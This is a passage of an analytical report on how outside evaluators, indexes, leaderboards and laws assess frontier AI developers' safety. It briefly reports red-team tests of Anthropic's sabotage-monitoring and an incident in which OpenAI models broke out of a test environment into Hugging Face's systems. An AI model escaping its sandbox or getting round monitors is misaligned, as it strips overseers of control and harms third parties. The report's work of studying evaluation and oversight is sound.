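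*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, such as whether a company states how much risk it will accept. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The paper also explains its scores and suggests an improvement for every company on every criterion, making it the most complete public account of companies' shortcomings among these ratings. The suggestions look achievable, since a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent. But the scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, so a company could raise its score by rewriting the document.

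Even exact scores can be hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and a third party had reported a result, the third party gave these settings 16.6 percent of the time and the developer never did. For 98 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases. A difference of that size could decide whether a model passes when results are reported as a coarse grade.

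### Judgments from inside a company

METR, the nonprofit that tested Anthropic's monitoring, has worked under several sets of publication rules. In 2025, METR reviewed drafts of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, both with and without the passages Anthropic planned to withhold. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval.

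As late as October 2026, however, Anthropic had the right to block one review entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed this right and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed. That is reassuring about this review, but the harm from such a right comes from reviews that are blocked, and the public may not know that those took place.

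Anthropic has since adopted different terms. It now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The first results appeared on 5 November. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it could help other companies speed up too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

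METR had negotiated the right to state whether its findings depended on redacted material. Such a statement reveals none of the evidence, but it keeps readers from assuming they have seen all of it. It also gives the company a reason to redact less, because a long list of omissions looks bad. Charnock and colleagues, who set out the range from no disclosure to a detailed report, describe a stronger version of this idea for companies that insist on the power to block a report. The company could withhold the findings, but the evaluator would still announce the purpose and dates of its visit. The audience could then treat a missing report as bad news, as in the theory of unravelling.

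They recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and would publish a reply stating which recommendations it will follow. They also warn that companies that decide when to invite evaluators may do so mainly when they expect a good result.

When an evaluator publishes a judgment without the evidence behind it, readers have to trust the evaluator's expertise as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is too much to ask of readers at present, because there is no settled method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Financial auditors can check accounts against agreed standards, but AI evaluators often have to decide what would count as evidence, and other researchers cannot improve on that decision without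 seeing what it was based on.

This argument is strongest for evidence about how models behave, and weaker for details that would help a competitor or an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. It also proposes four assurance levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the fourth they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the first level, recommends the second for leading companies in the near term, and describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible.

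Any grade would be more useful with an assurance level, which distinguishes a safe model from one that nobody has examined closely. But assurance levels might also give companies a new incentive to stop at a threshold. If customers ask only for a "level 1 audit", a company has no commercial reason to allow a deeper one.

### Changes in the indexes over time

The transparency index is the longest-running series of ratings of leading AI companies. In its first edition, published in October 2023, ten companies averaged 37 points out of 100. In the second, seven months later, 14 companies averaged 58. The researchers used the same 100 indicators both times, but they searched public sources themselves for the first edition, while for the second they asked companies to report on their own practices and published the answers.

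Companies disclosed new information relevant to about 17 indicators each during that process, which accounts for most of the improvement. The index therefore quickly changed what companies published. The improvement is weaker evidence that they changed how they built their models, since a company can answer a questionnaire without making its model safer.

In the 2025 edition by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score fell to about 40. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 points and Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the decline comes from changes to the index, because the researchers introduced new and more demanding indicators and added companies that disclose little. They also concluded that companies had become less transparent. Both explanations are probably correct, but the averages cannot show how much each contributed. To measure a trend, an index would have to keep some of its old indicators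 each time it adds new ones.

The Future of Life Institute's grades have risen slowly. The table shows the five companies for which the comparison is simplest.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five improved between the first two editions, but the institute also reduced the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so a company could move up a grade without doing anything differently. Some gains did follow real decisions. For example, the July edition credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Such a policy might help employees expose a danger, but it does not directly change how a model behaves.

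A company can also weaken its promises between ratings. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised safety policies made commitments less specific or less strict without clearly explaining why. Some of these revisions may have been sensible corrections, but outsiders cannot easily tell because companies often do not list or justify their changes. Many policies also use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An evaluator that compares each new policy with the old one line by line would make weakened commitments visible even if the company's overall score stayed the same.

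### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence that developers adapt to an evaluator's rules comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It measures voters' preferences rather than safety, so it shows only how companies pursue a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operator let some companies test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

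This is the hidden resubmission problem from the earlier models. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring variant will then score about 20 points above its true level on average. If the operator collects fresh votes on the released model, most of this inflation will disappear, but the company will still have learned which style of answer voters prefer.

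Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received about 19 percent of all the leaderboard's data and OpenAI about 20 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30 percent. To measure the data's effect, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. With more of the data, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that imitates the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it did no better on a general knowledge test.

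LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard, replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. It argued that letting one company submit more models than another was not unfair, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody could use them. But even if every company may submit as many variants as it likes, the statistical problem remains, because the published score still depends on how many variants the company tried. Readers need to know that number. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard. This is fair, and the experiment therefore probably overstates how much the data would raise a real ranking.

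Llama 4 also showed that a company can enter a different model from the one it releases. Meta's entry, an experimental version tuned for conversation, came second. After users noticed the difference, LMArena added the public version, which ranked 32nd, and changed its rules. Safety evaluators face the same risk whenever a developer supplies the model for testing, so they should repeat at least part of the test on the version customers receive.

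### Faults that developers have repaired

Companies have fixed specific faults after evaluators reported them privately. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reports that the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider who combined these flaws with another attack could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led OpenAI to make engineering changes or train its filters further.

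The public learned about these faults only after OpenAI had fixed them, so fear of a bad public result cannot fully explain the company's speed. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a flaw that criminals could use against its customers, and the evaluator told it where the flaw was. A detailed diagnosis is most useful when the developer already has reason to fix the problem.

Evaluators working inside companies have had similar results. After three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page private report. It told the public that it had found several new weaknesses, that Anthropic had since patched some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026, two evaluators from METR and Redwood Research finished a similar three-week test at OpenAI and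 also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic patched the most serious weaknesses or the easiest ones, or whether the patches work. The company reply that Charnock and colleagues propose would show which weaknesses were patched, and a retest would show whether the patches work.

Access also affects what an evaluator can diagnose. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved. They originally had two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to further visits, six days in total, so that they could address gaps in drafts of their report.

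Other responses changed what a company wrote or measured. OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review how it had tested whether people could retrain its downloadable gpt-oss models for harmful uses. According to the models' documentation, OpenAI acted on 11 of the experts' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 the experts considered most urgent. It added training data, replaced an outdated virology test and clarified several claims. These changes made the risk assessment more reliable, which could matter greatly to the decision to release the models, but they added no safeguards to them.

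METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have had a similar effect. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also examined what Anthropic had withheld from the public. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. One weakness was an employee survey too small and vague to show much about the overall risk. In an updated review, METR noted that the report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

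The dispute continued over Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", a level that mattered for an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

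The public statement was accurate about which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, but it hid how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in a securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have contributed to this decision, but Anthropic did not say that it had, and five days is a short time for a company to reconsider such a large question. The change was in how Anthropic classified the risk, and it may or may not lead to stronger safeguards.

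The documented cases suggest that private reports lead to quick repairs when a fault is narrow and easy to reproduce, and that published criticism more often leads developers to change documents. This pattern could be misleading, because evaluators and companies have more reason to publicise a repaired fault than one that is still open, and a private report that a company ignored would usually leave no public trace.

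### Why the record cannot identify the best policy

None of these cases has a comparison group. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent after receiving a private diagnosis, but no similar company received the same finding in the form of a bare fail or a public score, so we can't tell whether the diagnosis worked better than the alternatives. Leading companies also faced new laws, serious incidents and pressure from employees in the same years, any of which could have caused a change that followed an evaluation.

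No one has measured whether disclosure leads developers to build safer models. Indexes count disclosures, MLCommons and Gray Swan measure behaviour in tests, and METR judges risks that have mostly not yet led to harm. If models give fewer unsafe answers in a test, they could be safer, or developers could have prepared them better for the test.

The small number of companies is harder to overcome. Suppose an evaluator randomly chose three of six leading developers to receive detailed diagnoses and gave the other three only a score. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Even if diagnoses had no effect, the three companies that received them would be the three that improved most one time in 20, so the experiment could barely detect even the largest possible effect.

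Evaluators could learn more about the effects of disclosure by comparing faults instead of companies. For each model, an evaluator could randomly divide the less dangerous faults it finds into two groups, describe one group in detail and report only the category of the other. After the next release, it could use new test items to check which faults remain in each group. An evaluator that finds 40 faults a year in each of six models would have 240 cases a year, though faults in the same model would not be fully independent. Evaluators should report any fault that could cause serious harm in full and leave it out of the experiment.

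### What the law requires developers to disclose

Laws on AI safety mostly require companies to disclose their own plans and assessments, and leave evaluators to negotiate what they may publish. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks developers of the most capable models to give their safety policies and risk reports to the EU's AI Office. Developers have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator learns much more than customers or investors do. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for an evaluator and cannot find one.

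California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety policy and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

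As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise little, since a company can't violate a commitment to act "as appropriate". For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety policies.

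The American federal government tests some models before release but says little about how. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days early. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

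A delayed release is expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to satisfy the government. Whether this makes models safer depends on what the government tests, and outsiders cannot judge that. Customers also cannot tell whether an approved model barely passed, or whether the government approved it for reasons unrelated to safety. The reasons for keeping test items secret do not apply to the framework's general standards, its procedures or the number of models the government has held back.

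### Verification bodies chosen by developers

Several proposals would create a market of government-licensed private evaluators, usually called independent verification organisations. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Virginia is studying the idea. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

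Supporters of independent verification argue that governments understand AI less well than the companies do and cannot update detailed rules fast enough. They therefore propose that the state decide what outcomes it wants and specialists work out how to test for them. Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote the idea, makes the case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under its proposal, companies volunteer for verification and receive a trusted label and greater legal certainty. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares the verifiers with the independent bodies that check aircraft, drug trials and company accounts.

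In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom colleague argues more specifically that transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois let companies assess themselves, whereas a verification organisation would test the products, as crash testers do. The difference is important because checking whether a company followed its own policy rewards cautious promises, while testing the product can reward safety if the test is hard to game.

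The main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. LawAI warns that verifiers would then compete for customers by being lenient, as in the models of lax certifiers. Licensing verifiers limits this only if the government notices the lenient ones and is willing to remove them, and noticing them takes expertise that the proposals assume the government lacks. Protecting certified companies from lawsuits would make the problem worse. A certificate would be worth more, so developers would have more reason to game the test, and they would lose less if their certified models caused harm.

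The crash-test comparison also leaves out that insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that carmakers do not choose it, and that it publishes ratings for each vehicle. A verification market could copy these features by having a public body assign the evaluator, charging all large developers a levy, and requiring publication of every result. Brundage and colleagues recommend related safeguards, including a body that inspects auditors and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

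Customers might also put pressure on developers. Brundage, who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses, insurers and investors could insist on an audit before dealing with an AI company. A buyer that relies on the result has more reason than the developer to want a strict auditor. But the buyer would mainly ask about risks to itself, and many of the worst harms from AI would fall on other people.

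LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also loses money by underestimating it. An insurer could charge less for each improvement in safety, which avoids the weak incentives on either side of a pass mark. But an insurer pays no more than the policy limit, so if a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster as a $100 billion one. Insurers might also keep their assessments from the public. A law could require each developer to publish the price it pays for a standard amount of cover, which would give everyone else a detailed safety rating backed by the insurer's own money.
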